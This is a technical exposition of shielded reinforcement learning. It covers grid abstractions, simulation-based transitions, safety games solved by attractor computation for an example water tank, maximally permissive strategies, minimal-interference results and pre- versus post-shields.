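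Smaller cells reduce the problem. With one-litre cells, the closed tank in the model drains no faster than it really can, and half-litre cells would add another hundred cells for almost no further benefit. But in $k$ dimensions, halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by $2^k$. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), halving the width increased a two-dimensional model of a bouncing ball from 900,000 cells to 3.6 million, and a model of one car following another from 190,000 to 1.5 million. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022), an earlier thesis on the same method, found that coarse grids could leave no safe action even in the initial state. It concluded that memory limits make the method most useful for systems with few dimensions and fixed bounds.

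### Shields from simulated transitions

Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, which makes it especially hard to compute the set of states they can reach. In the main example of the 2023 paper, an agent decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit a bouncing ball. A hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up, and each bounce removes 3% to 15% of the ball's speed. The agent must keep the ball from ever coming to rest, using as few hits as possible.

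Brorholt and colleagues define transitions between cells in the usual way and prove that a shield for the cells is then safe for the ball. However, they approximate the transitions by simulation rather than computing them rigorously, because an exact answer may take doubly exponential time for the ball and the problem is undecidable for dynamics with trigonometric functions. They place $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate each point for one period and record the cells where the simulations end. They handle random effects by sampling them in the same way or by assuming the worst case, such as the greatest loss of speed in a bounce.

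Simulating from sampled points can miss a cell that is reachable only from a point between them. The model then lacks a transition and the safety theorem no longer applies, so the evidence for these shields is statistical. Brorholt and colleagues ran an agent that chose random actions for a million episodes under each shield for the ball, and compared the results with JuliaReach, a tool that computes guaranteed over-approximations.

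| Cell width | How they found the transitions | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | simulation, $n=2$ | 1 min 50 s | an unsafe episode |
| 0.02 | simulation, $n=4$ | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe episode |
| 0.01 | simulation, $n=4$ | 19 min | no unsafe episode |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | initial state counted as unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

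At equal cell width, simulation was about 130 times as fast as the rigorous computation, and the two shields were nearly the same. For the simulated shields without an unsafe episode, the estimated probability of a safe episode was at least 99.9999%, with 99% confidence. This is strong evidence about random play but weaker evidence about a trained agent, because an agent that seeks reward could return thousands of times to a region where the model is missing a transition. Brorholt and colleagues chose random actions because a trained agent may already avoid danger and so fail to test the shield.

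More samples did not always produce a better shield. For a circuit that raises a voltage, with cells of width 0.05, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield under which no run was unsafe. Sampling three or four points found more transitions, so the algorithm classed the initial state as unsafe. The extra transitions were probably the start of spurious behaviours that the sparser sampling happened to miss. With smaller cells, a shield existed for every number of points tested.

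The later Uppaal Coshy tool still relies on simulation. It also samples random effects, because it cannot easily detect where chance enters a user's model. It built a 1,430,000-cell shield for the ball in 218 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues tested this shield on only 10,000 runs, all safe, so its statistical guarantee of 99.947% is much weaker than the one from 2023.

### Choosing coordinates that fit the motion

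Spurious behaviours often come from cells whose edges cut across the direction of motion. The 2024 paper by Brorholt and colleagues illustrates this with a point that circles the origin at a constant distance, around a disc-shaped obstacle. A point that starts outside the obstacle never hits it, but on a grid of 16 square cells, every cell is eventually marked unsafe. The four middle cells are unsafe because they overlap the obstacle, and the marking spreads to the outer cells because each contains some point that moves into an unsafe cell.

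In polar coordinates, one of the two dimensions is the distance from the origin, which never changes. The edges of the cells now run parallel to the motion, and no cells become unsafe beyond those initially marked for the obstacle.

The general method uses a function $f$ from the original state space to a new one, in which the grid lies. To find the successors of a cell $C$, the algorithm maps it back to the original space, applies the known dynamics $\delta$ there and maps the result forward again:

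$$f\big(\delta(f^{-1}(C),a)\big).$$

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield for the new cells is also safe in the original space. If several original states map to the same new state, $f^{-1}$ returns all of them, so the method is still sound but may be less precise. The proof again assumes that the transitions are correct, while the implementation uses the simulation method from 2023.

For the bouncing ball, replacing height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air, shrank the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and cut the computation time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. For a satellite steering among obstacles, polar coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the time from 161 seconds to 10. These comparisons are rough because the grid sizes were chosen by eye to make the shields look alike.

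The choice of coordinates requires some insight into the system. Energy and velocity work for the ball, but energy and height make every cell unsafe, because they determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling. The cart with the pole has no constant quantity like the ball's energy. Its new coordinate came from running the safety computation on a coarse grid for only three steps, fitting a cubic curve to the resulting boundaries and measuring the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400, a much smaller gain than for the ball.

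### Finite abstractions with uncertain probabilities

If a rule only has to hold with a certain probability, the model needs the probabilities of the possible next states as well as a list of them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses robust Markov decision processes for this case, in which each state and action has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of candidate distributions instead of a single one. An adversary picks a distribution from the set at each step, and the rule must hold with probability at least $1-p$ whatever it picks.

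A finite safety abstraction is then a function $\alpha$ that groups the states, possibly infinitely many, into finitely many abstract ones. Two states may share a group only if they have the same labels and the same available actions. They must also give rise to the same set of distributions over the groups:

$$\{\mu \circ \alpha^{-1} \mid \mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)\} = \{\mu \circ \alpha^{-1} \mid \mu \in \mathcal{P}(s',a)\}.$$

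Here $\mu \circ \alpha^{-1}$ gives the probability of landing in each group. The paper proves that a shield computed on the finite model then keeps the probability of a violation in the original process to at most $p$.

This condition is much stricter than the one for ordinary shields, and the tank's one-litre cells can easily fail it. Suppose the level rises by a uniformly random amount between 0 and 2 litres when the valve is open. The level then has a 5% chance of reaching 52 litres from 50.1 litres, and a 45% chance from 50.9 litres. Both levels have the same possible next labels, so the ordinary abstraction can treat them alike. An engineer who wanted to group them here would have to give both levels the same larger set of distributions, which makes the shield more cautious.

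The paper also shows how to learn the finite model from samples. As with simulated transitions, a transition that never appears may still exist, however many samples one takes. If the set of possible transitions is unknown, the paper therefore assumes that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 5%, for instance, and 149 samples in a row lead to the same next state, one can rule out any other next state with an error probability of at most 0.1%. This calculation does not work for the simulations of the bouncing ball, because the part of a cell from which the ball can reach some neighbouring cell may be arbitrarily small.

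In the experiments, the model was learned from between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, the sets of distributions in one version of the game *Pac-Man* were so large that no shield could meet the required probability. Once there was enough data to build them, the robust shields met their safety thresholds in every environment tested. Agents with shields built from the most likely probabilities alone often earned more reward, but these shields frequently missed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes.

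## Combining rule and model into a game and finding the winning region

The next step runs the safety automaton and the abstraction side by side on the same trace and treats the result as a game, because it takes both to show that opening the valve at 97 litres is a mistake.

### The product game

A game state is a pair $g = (q, q_M)$ of a state of the safety automaton and a state of the abstraction, so the set of game states is $G = Q \times Q_M$. In each round the environment picks a label $l$, the agent sees it and picks an action $a$, and both automata read the letter $(l,a)$:

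$$\delta\big((q,q_M),l,a\big) = \big(\delta(q,(l,a)),\; \delta_M(q_M,(l,a))\big).$$

Play begins with both automata in their initial states and never ends. The agent wins if play never leaves the safe set

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \;\cup\; \big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big).$$

In the states of $F \times Q_M$, the trace so far has not broken the rule. In the states of $Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)$, the environment has done something the abstraction rules out. These states count as safe even if the trace has broken the rule, because otherwise the environment could win with impossible moves, such as filling the tank while the valve is closed, and no action would ever be safe.

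The tank's abstraction never leaves its unsafe state, so the agent has won the game once the abstraction enters it. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all game states where this has happened into one, the paradise state. The name applies only to the game, since a real system that reaches this state has lost its guarantee. The states outside the safe set, $(Q \setminus F) \times F_M$, merge into a single error state.

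Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that $F_M$ contains no dead ends, which are states from which every infinite trace eventually leaves $F_M$. The real environment can never reach a dead end because its traces stay in $F_M$ forever. Without this assumption, the environment in the game could enter one and break the rule before having to leave $F_M$, and the shield would guard against something that cannot happen.

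For the tank, the safety automaton has eight states, including the error state, and the abstraction has 204, which makes 1,632 pairs. Most of these never occur, because both automata record the last action and the two records must match. One pair that remains is $(\text{O1}, O_{94})$, in which the agent has just switched the valve on at label 94. The valve situation already determines the last action, so this state can be written $(\text{O1}, 94)$. The six valve situations (O, O1, O2, C, C1 and C2) and the 99 labels that don't break the rule give 594 states. With the start, error and paradise states, the game has 597.

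### Which player moves first

In some shield papers, the agent moves first. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) models the same water tank this way. Each state is the current water level in whole litres. The agent opens or closes the valve, and then the environment picks an inflow of 0, 1 or 2 litres, limited by the valve setting, and an outflow of 0 or 1 litre.

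Both versions produce the same alternating sequence of labels and actions, and the shield permits the same actions in both, but they divide the sequence into rounds at different points. A state of the agent-first game corresponds to a pair $(g,l)$, where the environment has already picked the label $l$. This pair is winning if some action leads from it into the winning region $W$ of the environment-first game. A safe state $g$ belongs to $W$ if $(g,l)$ is winning for every label $l$.

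The difference can still mislead readers comparing two papers. In the agent-first game, an open valve at 99 litres is a winning position because the agent can close the valve now. In the environment-first game, the state $(\text{O}, 99)$ is losing because the agent has already chosen to leave the valve open at 99 litres, and the next label may be 100.

Move order matters if the agent has to act before it sees the current label. *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) illustrates this with the formula $G(r \leftrightarrow g)$, where the environment controls the signal $r$ and the system must produce an equal signal $g$ in the same step. A system that sees $r$ first can copy it, but one that moves first has to guess $r$ and cannot guarantee a match. The two settings are easy to convert into each other. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*,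 note that a system that sees the input first can enforce a formula exactly when a system that moves first can enforce the same formula with every output delayed by one step. In the tank games of both Alshiekh and Waga, the agent knows the current level when it acts, so this problem does not arise.

### Controllable predecessors and the attractor

To solve the game, an algorithm repeatedly asks from which states the agent can make sure that the next state lies in a given set $X$. These states are the controllable predecessors of $X$:

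$$\mathrm{CPre}(X) = \{\, g \mid \text{for every } l \in L \text{ there is an } a \in A \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in X \,\}.$$

The action may depend on the label, because the agent sees the label first.

To stay safe forever, the agent must be in a safe state now and be able to move to another state from which it can stay safe forever. The winning region therefore satisfies

$$W = F^g \cap \mathrm{CPre}(W).$$

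Other sets satisfy this equation too. The empty set does, and in the tank game so does the set that contains only the paradise state. The winning region is the greatest solution, and an algorithm finds it by starting with all safe states and discarding those that fail the test:

$$X_0 = F^g, \qquad X_{i+1} = F^g \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X_i).$$

From a state in $X_i$, the agent can stay safe for at least $i$ more rounds. Each set contains the next, so in a finite game the sequence stops changing after at most $|G|$ steps. The final set contains every other solution $Y$, because $Y$ is a subset of $F^g$, and if $Y$ is a subset of $X_i$, then $Y = F^g \cap \mathrm{CPre}(Y)$ is also a subset of $X_{i+1}$.

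The same computation can run from the environment's side. It then starts with the unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force play into the set collected so far:

$$A_0 = G \setminus F^g, \qquad A_{i+1} = A_i \cup \{\, g \mid \text{for some } l,\ \delta(g,l,a) \in A_i \text{ for every } a \,\}.$$

The final set is the attractor of the unsafe states. At every stage, $A_i$ is the complement of $X_i$, so the winning region is everything outside the attractor. In *Games on Graphs*, Giannetti (2024) describes this as a duality in which a safety game for one player is a reachability game for the other, who tries to reach the unsafe states.

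A state's rank is the stage at which it enters the attractor, which is the number of rounds within which the environment can force a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that flies over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. One cell has rank 1 because the wind can carry the drone into a building whether the drone flies north or east. The states of rank 2 and 3 lie farther from the buildings.

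### Solving the tank by hand

The tank's attractor is small enough to compute on paper. It starts with the error state alone.

In the first round, nine states are losing because the environment can choose a label that breaks the rule immediately. With the valve open, the label can rise by 2, so every state with an open valve at 98 or 99 is losing. With the valve closed, the label can fall by 1, so every state with a closed valve at 1 is losing.

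The three-second rule affects the result from the second round on. In $(\text{O2}, 96)$, the valve has been open for two seconds and the last label was 96. The environment can raise the label to 98. Closing the valve would then break the three-second rule, and leaving it open would lead to $(\text{O}, 98)$, which is already losing, so $(\text{O2}, 96)$ is losing too. In $(\text{O}, 96)$, the agent can close the valve when the label reaches 98, so that state is not removed.

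The table lists the labels at which each valve situation becomes losing.

| Valve situation after the last action | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Winning labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1: just switched on | 98, 99 | 96, 97 | 94, 95 | 1 to 93 |
| O2: on for two seconds | 98, 99 | 96, 97 | none | 1 to 95 |
| O: on, free to close | 98, 99 | none | none | 1 to 97 |
| C1: just switched off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 99 |
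| C2: off for two seconds | 1 | 2 | none | 3 to 99 |
| C: off, free to open | 1 | none | none | 2 to 99 |

A fourth round adds no states. An agent that is free to choose would lose only if both of its options led to losing states, and no label meets that condition. With a closed valve, for example, the label would have to be both at least 94 and at most 1. The attractor therefore contains 18 of the 594 states.

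The rows for O1, O, C1 and C contain the whole shield, because switching the valve on at label $l$ leads to $(\text{O1}, l)$, leaving it on leads to $(\text{O}, l)$, and so on. When the agent is free to choose, it may

- switch the valve on only at 93 or below,
- leave it on only at 97 or below,
- switch it off only at 4 or above,
- leave it off only at 2 or above.

During the first three seconds after a switch, the rule allows only one action. At other times, the shield usually allows either action. But it forces the agent to close an open valve at 98 and 99 and to open a closed valve at 1, and it delays some switches near the ends of the range.

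The physics confirms the upper limits. If the valve opens at 93.9 litres with maximal inflow and no water use, the tank holds 99.9 litres three seconds later, but if it opens at 94.0, the tank reaches 100 and overflows. The lower limits are about one litre stricter than they need to be because the safety automaton counts any level below 1 litre as a violation. Closing the valve at 3.5 litres would still leave at least half a litre after three seconds.

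Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two switching thresholds. Their shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres and, when the tank runs low, keeps it open until the level reaches 4. Their game has 602 states instead of 597. The difference probably comes from the ends of the range, since six valve situations at 100 levels, plus the error and paradise states, make 602. The paper also has a misprint. It describes the error state as the merger of all states in $F \times Q_M$, but these are the states in which the rule is intact. The set should use the complement, $Q \setminus F$, and leave out the states that belong to paradise.

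### A linear-time algorithm

The tank example needed three rounds, but a large game can need thousands, and recomputing $\mathrm{CPre}$ from scratch means scanning the whole game in every round. A faster algorithm examines each transition only once. For each state $g$ and label $l$, it keeps a counter $c(g,l)$ of the actions not yet known to lose.

1. Set every counter to $|A|$, the number of actions. Mark all unsafe states as losing and put them in a queue.
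2. Take a state $h$ from the queue. For each transition that leads from an unmarked state $g$ to $h$ under a label $l$ and an action $a$, reduce $c(g,l)$ by one.
3. If $c(g,l)$ reaches zero, mark $g$ as losing and add it to the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

For $(\text{O2}, 96)$ and label 98, the counter starts at 2. Closing the valve leads to the error state, so the counter falls to 1 when the algorithm processes that state. It falls to 0 when the algorithm processes $(\text{O}, 98)$. For $(\text{O}, 96)$ and the same label, the counter stops at 1, and the one remaining action is to close the valve. In every winning state, the final counter equals the number of actions the shield allows.

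The algorithm terminates because each state enters the queue at most once. For each queued state, the algorithm examines each incoming transition once, so the total time is proportional to the number of transitions, which is at most $|G|\cdot|L|\cdot|A|$. To find incoming transitions quickly, it needs a reversed copy of the game graph, an optimisation that Giannetti describes in detail.

Transitions into the paradise state never reduce a counter, so the algorithm can ignore them. In the tank game, that leaves about 3,000 transitions, not counting those at the start. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) saves further work by creating a counter for a state only when one of its successors is found to be losing, so the search never visits parts of the game far from losing states. For games too large to list state by state, tools compute the same fixed point on compact representations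 of sets of states. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on such games, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time solution of reachability games the most fundamental result in the book.

### Why the answer is correct and needs no memory

When the algorithm stops, all unsafe states are marked, so every unmarked state is safe. In an unmarked state $g$, every counter $c(g,l)$ is at least 1, so for every label $l$ some action leads to an unmarked state. If the agent always picks such an action, play stays among unmarked states forever and the agent wins.

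Suppose a marked state $g$ is not itself unsafe. The algorithm marked it because some counter $c(g,l)$ reached zero, so under the label $l$ every action leads to a state marked earlier. If the environment picks such a label in each state, every round takes play to a state marked earlier than the last. This cannot go on forever and can only end in an unsafe state, so the environment wins whatever the agent does.

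Every state is winning for exactly one of the two players, and the unmarked states are the winning region. The agent's strategy needs only the current game state and label. Remembering the whole history of play would not let the agent win from any other state, because the environment's strategy there defeats every response.

"No memory" refers to the game state, which already stores the relevant part of the past, such as when the valve last changed.

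Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study rules that require this record to be longer. They limit a vehicle's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), using a model whose states contain only the vehicle's position. Speed depends on two consecutive positions, acceleration on three and jerk on four. Cano and colleagues show that to limit the $k$-th derivative, each game state needs to store only $k$ positions, because the next position completes the sequence, and that some games have no winning strategy with fewer. On one benchmark, storing $k$ positions instead of the more obvious $k+1$ cut the synthesis time from 39.7 seconds to 1.92 seconds.

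Their algorithm starts with a list of actions, rather than a counter, for each stored history. It deletes an action when the environment could use it to reach a losing history, and a history becomes losing when its list is empty. This algorithm too must terminate, because it can delete each action from each list only once, and the lists that remain are the shield.

### When the initial state is losing

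If the initial state lies outside $W$, no shield exists and the specification is unrealizable. By the argument above, the environment in the model can force a violation against every agent, so a better learning algorithm or more training would not help. The real environment, however, may never make the moves that force a violation.

The tank game is unrealizable as it stands because the abstraction's start state accepts every label, so the environment can begin with a full tank and win before the agent acts. The fix is to assume that the tank starts with a label from 1 to 99 and let any other first label lead to paradise. The initial state is then winning, because the agent has at least one safe action from each of these labels.

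Sometimes the system cannot guarantee that it will follow the rule. Suppose the tank held 7 litres instead of 100. The tank may fill if the valve stays open and drain if it stays closed, so the agent eventually has to open a closed valve. The label is then at least 1, and three seconds later it can be 7, which is an overflow. A tank of 8 litres is just large enough, provided the agent opens the valve only at label 1.

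The environment's strategy also helps diagnose the problem. For the small tank, the environment drains the water while the valve is closed, and once the valve opens, it lets in 2 litres per second while nobody uses any. An engineer can decide whether this sequence is a real danger. If it is, one option is to relax the rule, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends where possible. With a minimum of two seconds per setting instead of three, reopening the valve adds at most 4 litres before the agent can close it again, and the 7-litre tank then has a shield.

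In other cases the environment wins only because the model allows moves that the real system cannot make. This happens, for example, in the game for the 100-litre tank with 25-litre cells.

Chatterjee and colleagues write that specifications are often unrealizable because they lack assumptions about the environment. Their algorithm repairs an unrealizable specification by removing a minimal set of the environment's moves from the game graph and then, if necessary, requiring the environment to make some of the remaining moves again and again. For the tank's start state, removing the two moves that begin with label 0 or 100 is enough.

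An assumption can make the game winnable and still be a poor one. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a system must eventually grant each request but may not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal, which is impossible if the environment cancels at every step. Assuming that cancel signals never arrive makes the game winnable, but the resulting system would ignore them. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore look for assumptions that are as weak as possible, and they show that there is not always a single weakest one.

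They also require that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. This excludes assumptions that implicitly restrict the system, but not assumptions that are false. An engineer could assume that the level in the 7-litre tank never reaches 0 or 7. The environment could satisfy this assumption, because people could use water exactly as fast as it flows in and stop when the valve closes. Every action that follows the three-second rule would then be safe in the game, but the real tank could still overflow.

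## Why safety games have a single most permissive strategy

Many strategies keep the water tank safe. One opens the valve when the level falls to 20 litres and closes it at 80, and another does the same at 10 and 90. Both are decent controllers, but a shield that enforced either of them would leave the learning agent nothing to decide. A shield needs a strategy that permits as much as possible without ever losing the game. A safety game has a single best strategy of this kind, because any two safe strategies can be combined into one that permits everything either of them permits and is still safe.

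### Strategies that return sets of actions

The idea of permitting several actions at each step comes from supervisory control. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) defines a supervisor as a function that maps the events so far to the set of events that may happen next. Its example is a coffee machine with two recipes, one with one grinding step and two brewing steps, the other with two grinding steps and three brewing steps. After the first grinding step, the supervisor permits both grinding and brewing, which leaves the choice of recipe to the machine. One supervisor is at least as permissive as another if, after every history, it permits every event the other permits.

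A strategy $\sigma$ for the safety game can likewise assign a set $\sigma(h) \subseteq A$ of permitted actions to each history $h$, which is a finite trace followed by the current label. A play is consistent with $\sigma$ if $\sigma$ permits every action in it. The strategy is winning if every consistent play stays in safe states forever and $\sigma(h)$ is nonempty for every history $h$ that can arise under $\sigma$. Without the second condition, a strategy could win by permitting nothing.

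In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) proposed comparing such strategies by the plays they allow. A strategy $\sigma$ subsumes $\sigma'$ if every play consistent with $\sigma'$ is also consistent with $\sigma$. Neither of the two tank controllers subsumes the other, since only the first opens the valve at 20 litres and only the second keeps it closed at 15. A strategy that allows either valve position between 10 and 20 litres, and between 80 and 90, subsumes both. A winning strategy is maximally permissive if it subsumes every winning strategy.

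Bernet and colleagues give two reasons to want a permissive strategy. If a fault makes one action temporarily unavailable, the controller may have another to use, and a designer who later wants to refine the controller has more behaviours to choose from. The second reason applies directly to shields, because a learning agent refines its behaviour throughout training and nobody knows in advance which actions will earn the most reward.

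### Staying in the winning region

The maximally permissive strategy allows exactly the actions that lead to a state in the winning region $W$:

$$\lambda(g,l) = \{\, a \in A \mid \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}.$$

For the tank, $\lambda$ consists of the four switching limits found earlier, together with the three-second rule.

If the initial state lies in $W$, then $\lambda$ is winning, because some action always leads back into $W$ and all states there are safe.

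The strategy $\lambda$ also subsumes every winning strategy. Suppose some winning strategy $\sigma$ allows a play that $\lambda$ does not. The first action in this play that $\lambda$ forbids leads to a state outside $W$, from which the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. Some play consistent with $\sigma$ therefore reaches an unsafe state, which contradicts the assumption that $\sigma$ is winning.

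The maximally permissive strategy is unique in the sense that any two such strategies would subsume each other and so allow the same plays. They could differ only after histories that neither allows. The strategy also needs no memory beyond the game state, even though it subsumes strategies that use memory, such as a controller that alternates between opening the valve at 20 litres and at 10.

A different argument, close to one that Ehlers and colleagues use for supervisors, explains why it matters that the objective is a safety property. All winning strategies can be combined into one that permits an action after a history whenever some winning strategy allows that history and then permits the action. Every finite play of the combined strategy is then a finite play of some winning strategy, so it contains no violation. Different beginnings of an infinite play may belong to different winning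 strategies, but the infinite play is still safe because any violation of a safety property would already appear in one of those beginnings.

That last step fails for liveness properties. Bernet and colleagues prove a converse, that in the general class of games they study, any game with a winning strategy that subsumes all others is in effect a safety game.

The result for supervisors is older, and Ehlers and colleagues trace it to Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 papers. If any supervisor satisfies the safety requirement and always leaves the system able to finish its task, there is a unique maximally permissive one. In *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge (1987) characterise the largest set of event sequences that a supervisor can enforce within a specification as the largest fixed point of an operator. For regular languages, they compute this set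 by starting with the whole specification and applying the operator repeatedly. The computation of $W$ follows the same pattern.

### The minimal-interference theorem

In the game, the environment plays against the agent. A learning agent instead acts in a Markov decision process, where the next state is random. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the shield has to block just as much in this setting.

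Suppose the shield blocks an action $a$ after the agent, the shield and the environment have produced some trace. By the theorem, some decision process $\mathcal{M}'$ fits the abstraction and could have produced the same labels and actions so far, but taking $a$ in $\mathcal{M}'$ makes the probability of a violation greater than zero, whatever the agent does afterwards.

The proof builds $\mathcal{M}'$ from the abstraction itself. Its states are pairs $(q_M, l)$ of an abstraction state and a label. When the agent takes an action $a$, the abstraction moves to $q_M' = \delta_M(q_M,(l,a))$, and $\mathcal{M}'$ draws the next label uniformly from

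$$\{\, l' \in L \mid \delta_M(q_M',(l',a')) \in F_M \text{ for some } a' \in A \,\},$$

the labels that the abstraction allows at that point. Every finite sequence of labels that the abstraction allows therefore has a positive probability, including the one observed so far.

The blocked action leads outside $W$, to a state from which the environment in the game can force a violation within some number $n$ of rounds. $\mathcal{M}'$ draws labels at random, and in each round it has a probability of at least $1/|L|$ of drawing the label that the environment would have chosen. The probability of a violation is therefore at least $|L|^{-n}$. This may be tiny, but it is positive, so a shield that must rule out violations has to block the action.

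For example, the tank's shield forbids switching the valve on at label 94. If the agent did so in $\mathcal{M}'$, the label would rise by 0, 1 or 2 each second, each with probability 1/3. The tank would overflow if the label rose by 2 three times in a row, which has probability 1/27, or about 3.7%. The agent could not reduce this risk, because closing the valve earlier would break the three-second rule.

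### What the theorem compares

By the theorem, the shield is the least restrictive of those that guarantee safety in every environment that fits the abstraction. The agent acts in only one of these environments, and the shield may block actions that are safe there.

Suppose the tank's real inflow is always 1 litre per second, although the abstraction allows up to 2. The level then rises by at most 3 litres in three seconds, so the agent could safely switch the valve on at labels 94, 95 and 96, but the shield forbids it. A more permissive shield would work for this tank but fail for another tank that fits the same abstraction and has a stronger inflow.

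Experience does not loosen the shield either. In 100 seconds with the valve open, the label in the real tank has never risen by 2 in one second. The theorem requires only that $\mathcal{M}'$ could have produced this record, and it could, with a probability of about $(2/3)^{100}$, or $2.5 \times 10^{-18}$. Most people would take such a low probability as overwhelming evidence against $\mathcal{M}'$. An engineer who trusts this evidence can lower the maximum inflow in the abstraction and solve the game again, at the risk that the new abstraction is wrong.

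The process $\mathcal{M}'$ also only has to reproduce the labels, while the agent may observe much more. For example, an inflow meter may show the agent that the inflow is low today, but the shield does not receive that reading and has to assume the maximum inflow.

Heck and colleagues avoid this gap by computing the shield from the decision process itself. If the rule must never fail, the classical shield then meets their condition that it never block a safe policy. Once a rule may fail with a given probability, however, some environments have no shield that is both safe and maximally permissive. If the shield is computed from a coarser abstraction, "safe" in their condition means safe in every environment the abstraction allows. Such a shield would overrule a policy that switches the valve on at 95 litres, even though that policy is safe in the tank with the weak inflow.

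Heck and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, a maximally permissive shield may block most actions because it doesn't account for how unlikely a violation is.

### Interference sets

The theorem of Alshiekh and colleagues concerns one blocked action at a time. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), instead defines minimal interference in terms of all the situations in which a shield would interfere with an agent.

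Let $S(\tau,o)$ be the set of actions that a shield $S$ permits after a trace $\tau$ and a new observation $o$. The interference set of $S$ for an agent is

$$J_S(\text{agent}) = \{\, (\tau,o) \mid \text{the unrestricted agent might choose some } a \notin S(\tau,o) \,\}.$$

If the shield corrects actions after the agent has chosen them, the set contains the situations in which it would replace a choice the agent might make. A shield is correct if no agent can break the rule under it. It is minimally correct if it is correct and

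$$J_S(\text{agent}) \subseteq J_{S'}(\text{agent})$$

for every agent and every correct shield $S'$.

Each half of the definition is easy to satisfy alone. A transparent shield, which permits everything, has an empty interference set for every agent but is usually not correct. A shield that replaces every decision with that of a known safe controller is correct but interferes with almost any other agent.

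Cano Córdoba proves that a minimally correct shield never interferes with an agent that is already correct. A shield that permits exactly what such an agent would do is correct and never interferes with the agent, so by the inclusion above, the minimally correct shield doesn't either. The thesis also proves that there is at most one minimally correct shield, apart from the choice of replacement actions in shields that correct actions.

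In a safety game, the minimally correct shield permits exactly the actions in $\lambda$. Any action it blocks would lead outside $W$, where the environment can force a violation, so no correct shield can permit that action in the same situation.

The proof tacitly compares the two shields only on traces that the strict one allows. The inclusion holds under this restriction but can fail without it, and the definition leaves it out. For example, a strict shield that never has the valve open above 60 litres could permit any action for an open valve at 98 litres and still be correct, because that situation never arises under it. The maximally permissive shield closes the valve at 98 litres, so its interference set contains a situation that the strict shield's set does not.

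The thesis in turn corrects an earlier definition from 2017, which required a shield to allow every trace that never breaks the rule. Suppose an agent opens the valve at 95 litres, and the tank doesn't overflow because someone happens to take a long shower. The earlier definition would require the shield to allow this trace. But the shield has to allow or block the action before the shower happens, so it must take into account everything that could follow.

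### Permitting the most and disturbing the least

In any single situation, the maximally permissive shield disturbs the agent least, because every other correct shield that lets the situation arise blocks at least the same actions. Over a whole run, however, a stricter shield may intervene less often.

A robot reaches a fork between a narrow corridor and a wide one. Its policy chooses the narrow corridor but, once inside, repeatedly steers toward the wall. The maximally permissive shield lets the robot enter, because the corridor is safe as long as the robot drives straight, and then overrides its action at each of the next hundred steps. A stricter shield would block the narrow corridor at the fork and might never have to intervene again.

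The stricter shield does better only because its designer knew how this robot would behave. A second robot might drive straight down the narrow corridor to reach a reward at the end, and the stricter shield would block it needlessly. Designers compute a classical shield before training, so they don't yet know which of the two robots the agent will resemble. Only the maximally permissive shield never disturbs any correct agent. Its advantage is smaller once the agent's habits are known. Shields for recovery after errors use other measures, which count deviations over time.

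Interference sets also treat all interventions alike. Forcing a car to brake gently and forcing it to swerve each count as one intervention, although they affect a passenger differently. Cano Córdoba considers this a drawback of the definition and suggests giving each intervention a numerical cost where the difference matters. The thesis uses such costs for its fairness shields, which keep a series of decisions fair between groups of people while minimising the cost of the corrections.

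Maximal permissiveness also doesn't determine what a shield should do after it blocks an action. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a shield that corrects actions to use any fixed replacement that stays in $W$. If several replacements are safe, the minimal-interference theorem holds for any of them, whether the replacement is close to the action the agent chose or undoes the agent's work.

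## Placing the shield before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues propose two ways to keep an agent from taking an action that leaves the winning region. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield in recent papers, gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

### The two machines

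Both shields are finite-state machines whose states are the game states $G$ and which start in the game's initial state. In each round, the preemptive shield reads the current label $l$ and outputs $\lambda(g,l)$, the set of actions that the maximally permissive strategy allows because they lead to a state in $W$. The agent picks an action $a$ from this set, and the shield moves from $g$ to $\delta(g,l,a)$.

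The post-posed shield reads the label together with the agent's proposed action $a$, and outputs a single action:

$$\lambda_{\text{post}}(g,l,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \lambda(g,l),\\ a' & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a'$ is a fixed substitute from $\lambda(g,l)$. The shield then moves to $\delta(g,l,\lambda_{\text{post}}(g,l,a))$. In a winning state $\lambda(g,l)$ is never empty, so a substitute always exists.

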